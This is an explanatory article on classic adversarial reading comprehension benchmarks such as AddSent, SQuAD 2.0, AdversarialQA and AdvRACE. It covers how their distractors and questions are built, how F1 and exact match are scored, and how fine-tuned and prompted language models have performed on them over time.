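# Re-evaluating language models on classic adversarial reading comprehension tests

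## What do the classic adversarial reading tests ask of a model?

In a reading comprehension test, a model gets a passage and a question about it, and a program compares the model's reply with an answer that a person has marked. Neural networks' scores on these tests rose quickly after 2016, and several groups of researchers suspected that the scores overstated how well the models could read. A model can often find the right phrase by looking for the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Adversarial reading comprehension tests are designed to catch models that rely on this shortcut.

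Three adversarial reading tests became standard between 2017 and 2020. AddSent adds a misleading sentence to the passage, SQuAD 2.0 mixes in questions that the passage does not answer, and AdversarialQA consists of questions that people wrote while trying to defeat a particular model. All three build on SQuAD 1.1 and reuse its passages, its format and most of its scoring. Their designers targeted systems that are now long obsolete. Researchers have since run newer language models on the same tests, and what the scores mean depends a good deal on how people made the items and how the tests are scored.

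### SQuAD 1.1 and its two scores

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online, read each paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted each answer in the text. The workers saw an on-screen reminder to use their own words, and the interface disabled copy and paste. Most later work uses version 1.1, a revised release.

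The task is extractive question answering, in which the model answers by copying a span, an unbroken run of words, from the passage. The model gets no list of options, but in SQuAD 1.1 the passage always contains the answer.

One sample passage, about rain, describes precipitation as a product of "the condensation of atmospheric water vapor that falls under gravity" and explains that droplets "coalesce via collision with other rain drops or ice crystals within a cloud". The marked answer to the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", and the marked answer to "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?" is "within a cloud".

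Rajpurkar and colleagues score replies in two ways, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives a reply one point if it is identical to a reference answer and zero otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for words shared by the reply and the reference. It treats both texts as unordered bags of words and combines precision P, the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the reply.

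F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a model answers the question about droplets with "ice crystals within a cloud", its reply has four words once the article is removed. The reference has two, "within" and "cloud", and the reply contains both. So P = 2/4, R = 2/2, and F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.67. Exact match is 0. Each question in the development and test sets has at least three reference answers from different people. The scoring program uses the best match among them, then averages over all questions. Papers usually report that average out of 100.

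F1 measures only the word overlap between an answer and the reference. A model that wrongly answers "Super Bowl 50" when the reference is "Super Bowl XXXIII" gets 0.67. A chat model that gives the right answer in a full sentence loses much of the credit. People lose points too, and on the first version of SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance at 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1. Most of the mismatches came from phrases that one person included and another left out, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

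### How AddSent builds a distractor

By 2017 the best system had reached 84.7 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, compared with 91.2 for people. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, doubted that the gap in understanding was nearly that small. Dirk Weissenborn and colleagues had already argued that simple heuristics could answer many SQuAD questions, such as looking near the question's keywords for a phrase of the right type, like a person for "who" or a date for "when". Training on SQuAD does little to discourage this. Wang and Bansal (2018) pointed out in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* that most SQuAD answers are in a sentence whose structure resembles the question, so a model that relies on that resemblance is rarely wrong.

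Jia and Liang added a distractor to the passage, a second sentence that looks like it answers the question. The distractor must not answer the question or change the correct answer.

Jia and Liang's best-known example uses a passage from the Wikipedia article on Super Bowl 50. The passage says that Peyton Manning, at 39, was the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl, and that the previous record belonged to John Elway, who was 38 when he won Super Bowl XXXIII. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" An ensemble of several trained copies of BiDAF, a neural reading system from 2016, answered correctly. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, the system answered "Jeff Dean".

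The AddSent procedure produces such sentences. Jia and Liang print only the finished quarterback distractor and explain the procedure using other questions, so its intermediate stages given here are reconstructed from their rules.

1. Alter the question. The program swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It changes names and numbers to a close neighbour in GloVe, a table of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts lie near each other. Here "38" becomes "37", "XXXIII" becomes "XXXIV" and "Super" becomes "Champ", and the program now has a question about a quarterback who was 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. This question needs no antonym, but in one about television distribution the same step turned "domestic" into "foreign". If the step changes nothing, the procedure stops and the item stays as it was.

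2. Invent an answer of the same type. Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and chose one stock fake answer for each by hand. John Elway is a person, and the stock person is Jeff Dean.

3. Turn the pair into a statement. About fifty handwritten grammar rules convert the altered question and the fake answer into a declarative sentence. For the quarterback the raw output would be something like "The name of the quarterback who was 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV is Jeff Dean." It is often worse than that. Jia (2020), in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, shows every stage for the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", where the rules yield "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881."

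4. Have people correct it. Five crowdworkers edit each raw sentence independently. Three others then throw out any version that is ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer. The Tesla sentence came out as "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." The jersey number in the quarterback sentence presumably entered at this point, since none of the published steps would turn an age into a jersey number.

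5. Append it. The sentence goes at the end of the passage, and the question and the correct answer stay the same. Jia and Liang call this position somewhat arbitrary. A distractor at the start would displace the topic sentence, and one in the middle might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

Up to five approved sentences can remain after step 4, and the two test sets differ in how they choose among them. AddSent tries each one on the model under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. The test therefore differs slightly from model to model, and the score is a worst case over up to five attempts. AddOneSent picks one sentence at random without using any model, so every model is tested on the same passages. Some items in both sets have no distractor because no sentence remained after step 4, so the average drop somewhat understates the effect on the items that do have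 one.

### The 2017 scores

Jia and Liang drew 1,000 questions from the SQuAD development set and ran sixteen published models on them. They had used only four of the sixteen while designing the method. They also gave each item to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. The scores are F1, and the AddOneSent average for the sixteen models is the mean of the individual scores that Jia and Liang list.

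| | Original passages | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of sixteen models | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Logistic regression baseline | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

AddSent cut the average model's score by more than half. The single-model version of Mnemonic Reader lost the least of the sixteen models, but it still fell by 32 points. A model's clean score, its score on unaltered passages, was a poor predictor of its score under AddSent. The model with the highest clean score fell from 81.1 to 39.4, only a few points above the average under AddSent.

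The 13-point human drop on AddSent comes mostly from the worst-of-five rule, rather than from distractors making the questions ambiguous. Someone who slips at random on 5% of questions will slip at least once in five tries about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), with or without a distractor. On AddOneSent, which does not compound slips this way, people lost 3.4 points while the sixteen models lost 29 on average. The models' ten-point gap between the two sets comes instead from differences in how the distractors are worded, since a fixed model gives the same answer each time it gets the same passage and only some wordings make it answer wrongly.

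Jia and Liang looked at questions that models and people answered correctly on the original passage but incorrectly on the altered one. For the four models they studied closely, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. They also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence could be taken as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

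Jia and Liang use the term overstability for a model's tendency to keep treating a sentence as an answer after an edit has changed its meaning. Image classifiers have the reverse problem, since invisible noise can change their output even when the image's content stays the same. Overstability predicts which questions a model should still answer correctly, and the data fit fairly well. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble still got right, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, against 21.0% of those it got wrong. With that much overlap, the true sentence matches the question better than the distractor does. Short questions were also safer, since changing one content word may leave the distractor with almost no words in common with the question. A distractor for a long question still shares many words with it after one is changed.

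The added text did not need to be grammatical to mislead the models. In a harsher variant called AddAny, a program assembles ten words in any order, queries the model repeatedly, and keeps the words that lower its score most. The average F1 score of four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. In a five-word illustration, the added text is "tesla move move other george", and the model answers "george". However, AddAny needs access to the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers, and its word strings transferred less well between models than AddSent's sentences did.

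To test whether a model could learn to resist distractors, Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF with raw distractors, the output of steps 1 to 3, mixed into its training data. Its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distractor to the front of the passage and changed the stock fake answers, so that the fake person was Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. The retrained model scored 39.2, barely above the 34.3 of a copy trained without distractors. It had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and avoid a handful of names. Wang and Bansal responded with AddSentDiverse, which places the distractor at random and draws fake answers from a large pool. Later high scores on AddSent can therefore come from familiarity with how its distractors are built.

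### Questions with no answer in the passage

Step 1 of AddSent produces a question that resembles an answerable one but that the passage does not answer. Jia and Liang had proposed using such rule-based edits to make unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) tested this in *Know What You Don't Know* and found the edited questions too easy to spot. Their best system scored 89.6 F1 when trained and tested on a mix of SQuAD 1.1 questions and mechanically edited ones. The same architecture scored 67.6 when the mix instead used unanswerable questions written by people.

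SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 human-written questions to the existing SQuAD data. Crowdworkers received a whole SQuAD article and, for each paragraph, wrote up to five questions that were unanswerable from that paragraph alone. They also saw the original SQuAD questions for inspiration, which kept the new ones similar in style.

Each question also had to concern people, places or things mentioned in the paragraph, because otherwise counting shared words could identify it as unanswerable. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible answer of the type the question asks for, which the worker then highlighted. If the question asks what company someone founded in 1992, some company should appear in the text. The edit that makes a question unanswerable can be small. In an example from the workers' instructions, "the local government" replaces the programme in "What is decentralization according to the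 United Nations Development Programme?" The paragraph still contains the programme's definition, which becomes the plausible answer.

A paragraph on the history of the US Endangered Species Act mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name it. "Bald Eagle Protection Act" is wrong, but it is the plausible answer because it is the name of a law and appears right after the treaty.

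The plausible answers were in effect distractors already present in the paragraph. When the systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested answered an unanswerable question, they gave exactly the phrase highlighted as plausible between 48.6% and 55.0% of the time, depending on the system. People who mistakenly answered such a question gave that phrase 46.4% of the time.

The team also sorted 100 of the unanswerable questions by hand. Of these, 21 swapped a name, number or date and 20 used an antonym, and AddSent makes both kinds of edit too. Others relied on a negation or an impossible condition, and 24 asked for information the paragraph didn't contain. Another 7 did have an answer. A model gets no points for finding it, so even a model that handled every question correctly would score somewhat below 100.

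On an unanswerable question, abstaining (declining to answer) earns 1 under both exact match and F1, and any other reply earns 0. Answerable questions are scored as before, so abstaining on one earns 0. The systems of 2018 estimated the probability that a question had no answer and abstained when it passed a threshold, which the researchers tuned on the development set. A model's SQuAD 2.0 score therefore depends partly on how readily it has been set to abstain.

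In the SQuAD 2.0 test set, 4,332 of the 8,862 questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstains scores 48.9 F1. The best system in the paper scored 66.3, about 17 points higher, but the same architecture scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. People scored 89.5. That score uses a majority vote over an average of nearly five answers per question, while the human score of 91.2 on SQuAD 1.1 uses one person's answer to each question, so the two human scores are not strictly comparable.

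### Questions that a model has already failed

AddSent follows a recipe, and the people who wrote questions for SQuAD 2.0 never saw a model's replies. For AdversarialQA, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, had crowdworkers write questions against a live model. A worker read a SQuAD passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer, and the model then gave its own. If the two answers overlapped with an F1 above 40%, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker tried again; this threshold accepts "New York City" for "New York". Only questions the model got wrong went into the dataset. The team used three models, all trained on SQuAD 1.1: BiDAF; BERT, a transformer network first trained on large amounts of raw text; and RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. The questions collected with each model form one part of the dataset, with 10,000 for training, 1,000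 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%. Three other people then tried every validation and test question, and the team discarded those on which none of them matched the original answer. The remaining questions are hard for people too, with human F1 on the test sets at 78.5 for the BiDAF part, 76.9 for the BERT part and 73.7 for the RoBERTa part. A sample from the RoBERTa part on the project's website, AdversarialQA, asks for the pseudonym of an artist born to wealthy parents in Warsaw. The passage never uses the word "pseudonym", so the reader has to infer the answer from the statement that Tamara de Lempicka was born Maria Górska. The Hugging Face page for Dynabench QA, a collection built up over several rounds, lists AdversarialQA as the first round.

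### Ignoring a decoy, noticing a gap, answering a hard question

These tests are all called adversarial, but a model can fail them for unrelated reasons. In an AddSent item, the passage still contains the right answer in its original sentence, and the model only has to ignore the decoy. The same question also exists without the decoy, so one can attribute the difference between the clean and AddSent scores to the added text, or at least to the fact that something was added. Neither SQuAD 2.0 nor AdversarialQA allows this comparison.

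On the unanswerable half of SQuAD 2.0, every span is wrong, and the model has to detect that the passage doesn't contain the answer. AddSent never tests this. A model that always picks the best-matching sentence, and is good at telling a near match from a true one, could do very well on AddSent and still answer every unanswerable question, because it never rejects its best match as too weak. A model that declines to answer too often gains points on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions but loses them on answerable questions in both tests.

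AdversarialQA passages contain the answer and no planted decoy, and each question is one that a particular model got wrong. In samples of 100 questions that Bartolo and colleagues read, the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD questions but only 8% of those in the BiDAF part. Questions that workers wrote against a model tend to require paraphrase, background knowledge or a chain of inferences, so a model that no distractor would fool may still score poorly because its reasoning is weak.

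Selecting questions that a model failed also makes the scores harder to interpret. The BERT model used to collect the questions has an exact match of 0 on its own part of the dataset, because that part contains only questions it answered incorrectly. Bartolo and colleagues retrained BERT ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples, and the retrained copies averaged 18.9 exact match and 29.4 F1 on the same test questions. The corresponding figures for RoBERTa were 16.1 and 26.7. The copies were no better than the original and got different questions wrong by chance, so a new model that scores about 20 on the BERT part has not yet shown any improvement over BERT.

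## Did fine-tuned pretrained models recover on the 2017 distractor sentences?

Fine-tuned models recovered most, but not all, of what earlier models lost to the 2017 distractors. In published results, the 2017 model with the best F1 on passages without distractors lost 42 points on AddSent, while the best fine-tuned model by 2023 lost about 10. The fine-tuned model still makes roughly two and a half times as many errors when the passage contains a distractor. A quirk in the test files makes progress up to 2019 look faster than it probably was.

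The models that Jia and Liang tested in 2017 learned the task from scratch on SQuAD. From 2018, researchers mostly started with a network pretrained on raw text, such as BERT, and fine-tuned it by training it further on examples of one task. Bowman (2021) compared F1 scores from the two generations in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*.

| Test set | ReasoNet, ensemble (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
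|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 |

ReasoNet had the highest clean score of Jia and Liang's sixteen models. BERT-Base and XLNet-Base are the smaller versions of two pretrained transformers, both fine-tuned without distractors. The gap between the clean score and the AddSent score shrank from 42 points for ReasoNet to 23 for BERT-Base and 20 for XLNet-Base. On AddOneSent, it shrank from 31 to 15 and 12. The error rate on AddSent, measured as 100 minus F1, fell from 61 for ReasoNet to 31 for XLNet-Base, and Bowman concluded that progress through 2019 had already cut errors in half.

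### The clean questions in the test files

The BERT and XLNet scores come from *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020), which tested whether scores on special-purpose test sets are stable enough to support conclusions. The researchers fine-tuned each model ten times on SQuAD 1.1 with different random seeds. BERT-Base averaged 63.7 on AddSent with a standard deviation of 0.57, and XLNet-Base averaged 69.2 with a standard deviation of 1.18. On the ordinary SQuAD development set, the standard deviations were 0.13 and 0.39. XLNet's lead of more than five points on AddSent is therefore real, but a difference of a point or two between two single training runs could easily be chance.

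Zhou and colleagues split the variance of a score into two parts to find the source of the instability. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the model answers example i correctly and 0 otherwise, and let N be the number of examples.

Var(score) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), where the second sum runs over all pairs i < j

The first part comes from answers that vary independently between training runs, and the second from answers that change together. For BERT, the second part was larger than the first on AddSent but smaller on SQuAD, largely because AddSent contains several versions of the same question. For example, one passage about the UN climate panel appears once with the distractor "It was suggested that the PANEL avoid nonpolitical problems" and once with the same sentence plus "by learning" at the end. If one distractor misleads a retrained copy of the model, the other will tend to mislead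 it too.

The formula treats each version of a question as a separate example and takes a plain average, whereas Jia and Liang's AddSent score counts only the worst answer to each question. Zhou and colleagues don't state which rule they used for their F1 scores, but it was very likely the plain average, because the two parts of the variance add up to the spread of the scores they report.

They also list 3,560 questions for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) reports that each file includes 1,000 original questions with no distractor. Removing these leaves 2,560 and 787. More than half of the AddOneSent file is thus ordinary SQuAD, so an average over the whole file will overstate any model's accuracy on questions with distractors.

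The effect can be estimated. Suppose BERT earned its usual 87.16 on the 1,000 clean questions. To average 72.33 over the whole AddOneSent file, it must have scored the following on the altered passages:

(1787 × 72.33 − 1000 × 87.16) / 787 ≈ 53.5

The same calculation for XLNet gives 61.8. The AddSent file yields almost the same two values, 54.5 and 61.3, as a plain average should, because AddOneSent draws its distractors at random from the same pool. ReasoNet's score of 50 needs a smaller correction, because only 213 of its 1,000 questions had no distractor. Without them, the score is about 41.6. On these estimates, XLNet made about a third fewer errors than ReasoNet on passages with a distractor, rather than half as many.

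### The best of nineteen models

Gupta and colleagues tested whether larger and better-trained models had resolved problems like this one. They fine-tuned nineteen models from five families (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, OPT, GPT-2 and T5), with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. For each challenge set, they reported the best score among the models that reached at least 85 on the ordinary test data, reasoning that only accurate models are candidates for real use.

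The highest AddSent score among the eligible models was 84.1, which is 9.7 points below the same model's clean score. The highest AddOneSent score was 85.0, or 8.8 points below. A typical fine-tuned model therefore scores lower than this. To make the AddOneSent results comparable, the next table counts only passages that contain a distractor. The first three scores in its middle column are the estimates derived above.

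| Model | Clean F1 | F1 with a distractor | Points lost | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 41.6 | 39.5 | 3.1 |
| BERT-Base | 87.2 | 53.5 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| XLNet-Base | 89.3 | 61.8 | 27.5 | 3.6 |
| Best of nineteen | 93.8 | 85.0 | 8.8 | 2.4 |

By this measure, the larger improvement came after XLNet-Base. The loss fell by 12 points between ReasoNet and XLNet-Base, and by almost 19 more between XLNet-Base and the best of the nineteen models.

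In the published AddSent scores, the loss caused by distractors fell from 42 points to 9.7, a drop of more than three quarters. The relative increase in errors changed much less. ReasoNet missed 3.2 times as many points with a distractor as on clean passages, and the best model still misses about 2.6 times as many (15.9 versus 6.2). The loss in points is mostly what matters to someone deciding whether to use the model, since it determines how often the model will be wrong. The ratio is more informative about whether distractors still mislead models at all, and they clearly do.

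If anything, the ratio understates the effect of distractors, because F1 also penalizes answers that start or end at a different word from the reference, and distractors have little effect on those errors. The best model's clean score of 93.8 is above the 91.2 that people scored on SQuAD 1.1, which suggests that much of its remaining loss comes from these boundary differences. If they accounted for 4 of the 6.2 missing points, the loss from misreadings would rise from 2.2 points to 11.9 with a distractor, a factor of more than five.

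Other results from the same experiments suggest that misleading wording is the problem. The best model lost only 1.3 points on SQuAD-hard, a set of harder SQuAD questions. When SQuAD questions were reworded in ordinary ways, the best model lost 1.4 points, but it lost 8.1 when the rewording was designed to mislead, nearly as many as when a distractor was added.

Gupta and colleagues don't name the model behind each of these best scores, though a single model probably achieved both, since the clean score works out to 93.8 for both AddSent and AddOneSent. It is therefore unclear from these scores whether the largest models did best. A simpler version of the task offers better evidence. The team showed each model a question with only the last sentence of the passage from Jia and Liang's data, and asked whether that sentence answered the question. T5-Large, with 737 million parameters, had the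 smallest drop of the nineteen models, from 94.4% accuracy on the ordinary version of the task to 79.7%, so it still got about one item in five wrong with no surrounding passage to confuse it. The T5 models with about 3 billion and 11 billion parameters both dropped further, so the largest model was not the most robust on this task.

The team also ran the SQuAD models through CheckList, a collection of small tests of basic skills such as handling negation or keeping track of who did what. Larger models generally passed more tests, but within each model family the gains levelled off before the scores became good.

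### Were citations of the 2017 result out of date?

Bowman compiled the table of scores to support his complaint that papers kept citing Jia and Liang's result without mentioning which models had failed, which implied that current models fail in the same way. His main example is a 2020 paper by the linguist Tal Linzen, which cites the 2017 result to support the claim that current deep learning systems' behavior on unfamiliar kinds of data "is unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans". Bowman objected that Jia and Liang's models predate pretraining, so he saw no reason to expect today's models to fail as often or in the same ways.

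Bowman thought the habit was widespread. In a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a language-processing conference, none examined a model newer than summer 2019 and five looked only at BERT. A reader of such a literature sees the successes of the newest models next to the failures of much older ones. Bowman also pointed out that researchers usually try to reproduce an earlier model's successes with each new generation but have little reason to reproduce its failures. He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone built the test to trick that model or a similar one.

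He was right about the size of the problem. ReasoNet's 42-point loss was about four times that of the best fine-tuned model in 2023. His own evidence was weaker than it looked, because the clean questions in the test files probably inflated the BERT and XLNet scores, but later results support his conclusion.

His suggestion that the failures might differ in kind is less well supported. When Linzen was writing, the pretrained models in the table still lost 15 and 12 points on AddOneSent as published, and about 34 and 28 points on the passages that contained a distractor. People had lost 3.4 points. On this test, models of the time behaved unlike people, and the problem with the citation was that it used evidence from obsolete systems to support a roughly correct statement. Even the best of the nineteen models lost about twice as much as people did, after the human score was corrected for unaltered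 questions in the same way.

A report can fairly cite Jia and Liang as evidence of the weakness and for the method that exposed it, but its numbers should come from a model of the period it discusses.

### The same attack on multiple-choice questions

All these results concern one set of distractors written for one dataset. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried a similar attack on RACE, a reading test with four answer choices per question, and named the resulting benchmark AdvRACE.

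Their distractors follow the AddSent recipe with some changes. When the word swaps leave a question unchanged, as happened with 28.9% of questions, a program inserts "not". The program then combines the altered question with one of the wrong answer options, instead of a stock fake answer, and puts the resulting sentence at a random place in the passage. It does this twice, so each passage receives two distractors, each containing a wrong option that also appears among the answer choices.

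In one item, a boy named Everett tries to persuade Mr. Hanson, a town councillor, to fund a skateboard park. One of the added sentences describes someone called Zimmerman "trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison" from building an art centre for children, which is one of the wrong options. A careful reader would notice that neither Zimmerman nor Mr. Morrison is in the story.

Si and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on the ordinary RACE training data and tested them on 4,934 questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

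| Model | Original | With two distractors | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 68.5 | 25.5 | 2.4 |
| XLNet | 79.9 | 54.1 | 2.3 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 83.7 | 62.3 | 2.3 |
| ALBERT-xxLarge | 86.0 | 69.2 | 2.2 |

BERT fell to the level of random guessing, while ALBERT, the strongest of the four, lost 17 points. As on SQuAD, models with better clean scores lost less. The last column shows that the distractors multiplied the errors of all four models by nearly the same factor. These results suggest that a better model makes fewer mistakes with distractors mainly because it makes fewer mistakes overall. BERT's factor might have been higher if random guessing didn't already score 25%, which limited how far its accuracy could drop.

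The comparison with people is harder to interpret here than on SQuAD. Annotators answered 50 questions from each version, getting all of the originals right but only 89.8% of those with distractors. Si and colleagues attribute the mistakes to ordinary misunderstandings of the text. That may be true, but the sample was small and annotators made no errors on the original questions, so the distractors could have caused some of the mistakes. ALBERT still lost more than people did, 17 points compared with 10, but the gap is smaller than the one Jia and Liang found in 2017.

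Another attack in AdvRACE changes the wrong options but not the passage. The team trained an ALBERT model to extract answers from passages, ran it on passages that did not state the correct answer word for word, and used phrases it rated highly as the new wrong options. ALBERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 52.0%, and RoBERTa's from 83.7% to 48.8%, while people got 95.9% right. A strong model's accuracy can therefore fall far more when wrong options are taken from the passage than when a sentence is added to it. Si and colleagues think this happens because the models rely heavily on matching text.

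### What the remaining errors look like

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, sorted 2,089 AddSent errors made by ELECTRA-small, a pretrained transformer with 14 million parameters. They found that 40.4% involved negation and 29.9% involved confused names, such as the wrong city or team, though these categories overlap. They also sorted the same errors by the model's answer and found that 20.7% came from the distractor and 30.6% were partial matches, such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos".

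These percentages deserve little weight. The paper is a university course project, and its totals are inconsistent. With 2,089 errors on 3,560 questions, the model would have been right 41% of the time, but the paper reports an exact match of 54%. Its breakdown by question type covers only 3,194 questions, and its conclusion mentions 200 failures. The 3,560 questions also appear to include the 1,000 without a distractor, and a distractor cannot have caused the errors on those.

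The negation figure is the most doubtful. AddSent's rules swap names, numbers and other words, but they do not insert a "not". The paper's example includes a sentence about what "some sources claim" the Panthers were expected to do, which does not resemble Jia and Liang's distractors. The count also covers only errors. If negation were just as common in passages the model handled correctly, the count would be misleading evidence that negation caused the errors.

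Confused names are more plausibly a lasting problem, because AddSent inserts a sentence with a wrong name or number of the right type. The partial matches are probably unrelated to the distractors, since models and people make such errors on clean passages too. But ELECTRA-small has less than a quarter of the parameters of the smallest model Gupta and colleagues tested, so its errors are a poor guide to those the best models still make.

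Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also report that after extra training that emphasized telling similar names apart, the larger ELECTRA-base reached an exact match score of 89.9 on AddSent, less than a point below its SQuAD score. But the training data included 1,779 AddSent examples, about half the test file, and 10,570 SQuAD questions, exactly the size of the development set that AddSent comes from. The model had probably seen many of the test questions and their answers during training.

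The scores from before that extra training are more useful, if they are accurate. ELECTRA-small's exact-match score fell from 78.2 on SQuAD to 54.0 on AddSent, and the score of ELECTRA-base, which has 110 million parameters, fell from 85.5 to 68.9. The larger model lost about 17 points and the smaller one 24, but the error rates of both roughly doubled.

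## How well do prompted and instruction-tuned models resist AddSent-style distractors?

Prompted GPT models resisted distractors much better than models fine-tuned on SQuAD. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, tested both kinds of model on the same passages. With one solved example in the prompt, the best GPT model lost about a fifth of its F1, while the fine-tuned models lost between 40% and 66%. But an earlier-generation GPT model lost no more than the later one, and in 2024 Meta's Llama 3 models still scored well below their level on passages without distractors.

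A prompted model receives the task as part of its input and gets no further training on it. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction, the passage and the question, while a one-shot or three-shot prompt adds one or three solved examples. Most of the GPT models here are also instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them on many tasks phrased as instructions so that they would follow new ones.

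Chen and colleagues used AddSentDiverse, whose scores can't be compared directly with those on AddSent. BERT, for example, scores about 64 on AddSent and 32 on AddSentDiverse.

### Two procedures with one name

Wang and Bansal designed AddSentDiverse as training data, with randomly placed distractors and varied fake answers. They tried it on a model derived from BiDAF that scored 84.7 on clean passages. The table gives the model's F1 after training on three data mixtures.

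| Training data | AddSent | Distractor at a random place | Distractor at the front, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 42.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| SQuAD and AddSent distractors | 79.6 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse distractors | 77.0 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The varied distractors made up only a fifth of the training data and cost about one point on clean passages.

Chen and colleagues used a different program that is also called AddSentDiverse. It is part of *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a toolkit for testing language models on altered text. Much of its code comes from Jia and Liang's original, according to the notes to TextFlint's *MRC Sample Class*. It also uses the original's fake answers, such as Jeff Dean for a person, Chicago for a place and 42 for a "how many" question. TextFlint always puts the distractor directly before the sentence that contains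 the right answer. Its version therefore mostly lacks the random variation in position and fake answer that gave AddSentDiverse its name.

The toolkit's example starts from the question "Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50?" The program turns "Super" into "Champ" and 50 into 40. It replaces both abbreviations with "UNICEF", its stock substitute for an organisation's initials. It uses "Kew Gardens" as the fake answer because the correct answer, the Denver Broncos, is a plural name. The result is "The UNICEF team of Kew Gardens represented the UNICEF at Champ Bowl 40."

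In AddSent, crowdworkers would have corrected that sentence, and other workers would have checked that it didn't contradict the right answer. TextFlint omits both steps. Jia and Liang's procedure also skips a question if none of its words can be changed, but TextFlint doesn't. Given a question such as "Who discovered it?", TextFlint could change nothing and still produce "Jeff Dean discovered it", which is no longer a distractor because it answers the question.

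### Why BERT scores 64 on one test and 32 on the other

About 9 points of the 31-point gap come from the 1,000 questions in the AddSent file that have no distractor. Without them, BERT's score falls from 63.7 to about 54.5, by the estimate derived earlier from Zhou and colleagues' figures. TextFlint drops any question for which it can't build a distractor, so its score includes no such questions. A weaker copy of BERT can't explain the other 22 points, because the two copies had almost the same clean score, 87.2 and 87.1.

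Faulty distractors probably explain some of them. Chen and colleagues list AddSentDiverse distractors for 9,292 of 9,868 SQuAD 1.1 questions, a success rate of 94%. Jia and Liang got usable distractors for only 787 of their 1,000 questions. If TextFlint's questions are similar, roughly one in six of its items has a distractor that Jia and Liang would have thrown out. Even if BERT got all of those items wrong, they would lower its score by only about 9 points.

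The wording may matter too. The more words a distractor shares with the question, the more likely it is to mislead a model that matches words. Raw sentences follow the question's wording closely, but a person's corrections can make them less similar. In Jia and Liang's example, the corrected sentence gives the quarterback a jersey number of 37 instead of an age.

The effect of the distractor's position is harder to judge. Moving distractors from the end of the passage to a random place lowered the score of Wang and Bansal's SQuAD-trained model by only two points. Gui and colleagues moved the answer within the passage without adding a distractor, and BERT's score fell by less than half a point. Neither experiment put a distractor directly before the answer sentence, where it can change what a pronoun seems to refer to. Jia and Liang's Super Bowl passage names Peyton Manning in one sentence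 and begins the next with "He is also the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl". If a question asked for Manning's age, TextFlint would insert its distractor between those two sentences, and "He" would seem to refer to the person named in the distractor, which might mislead a human reader too.

Gui and colleagues asked people to rate samples of altered text for plausibility and grammar, but not to answer the questions, so how often people would answer wrongly is unknown. Jia and Liang found that people lose only 3.4 points on AddOneSent, but that result doesn't apply to distractor sentences that nobody has corrected.

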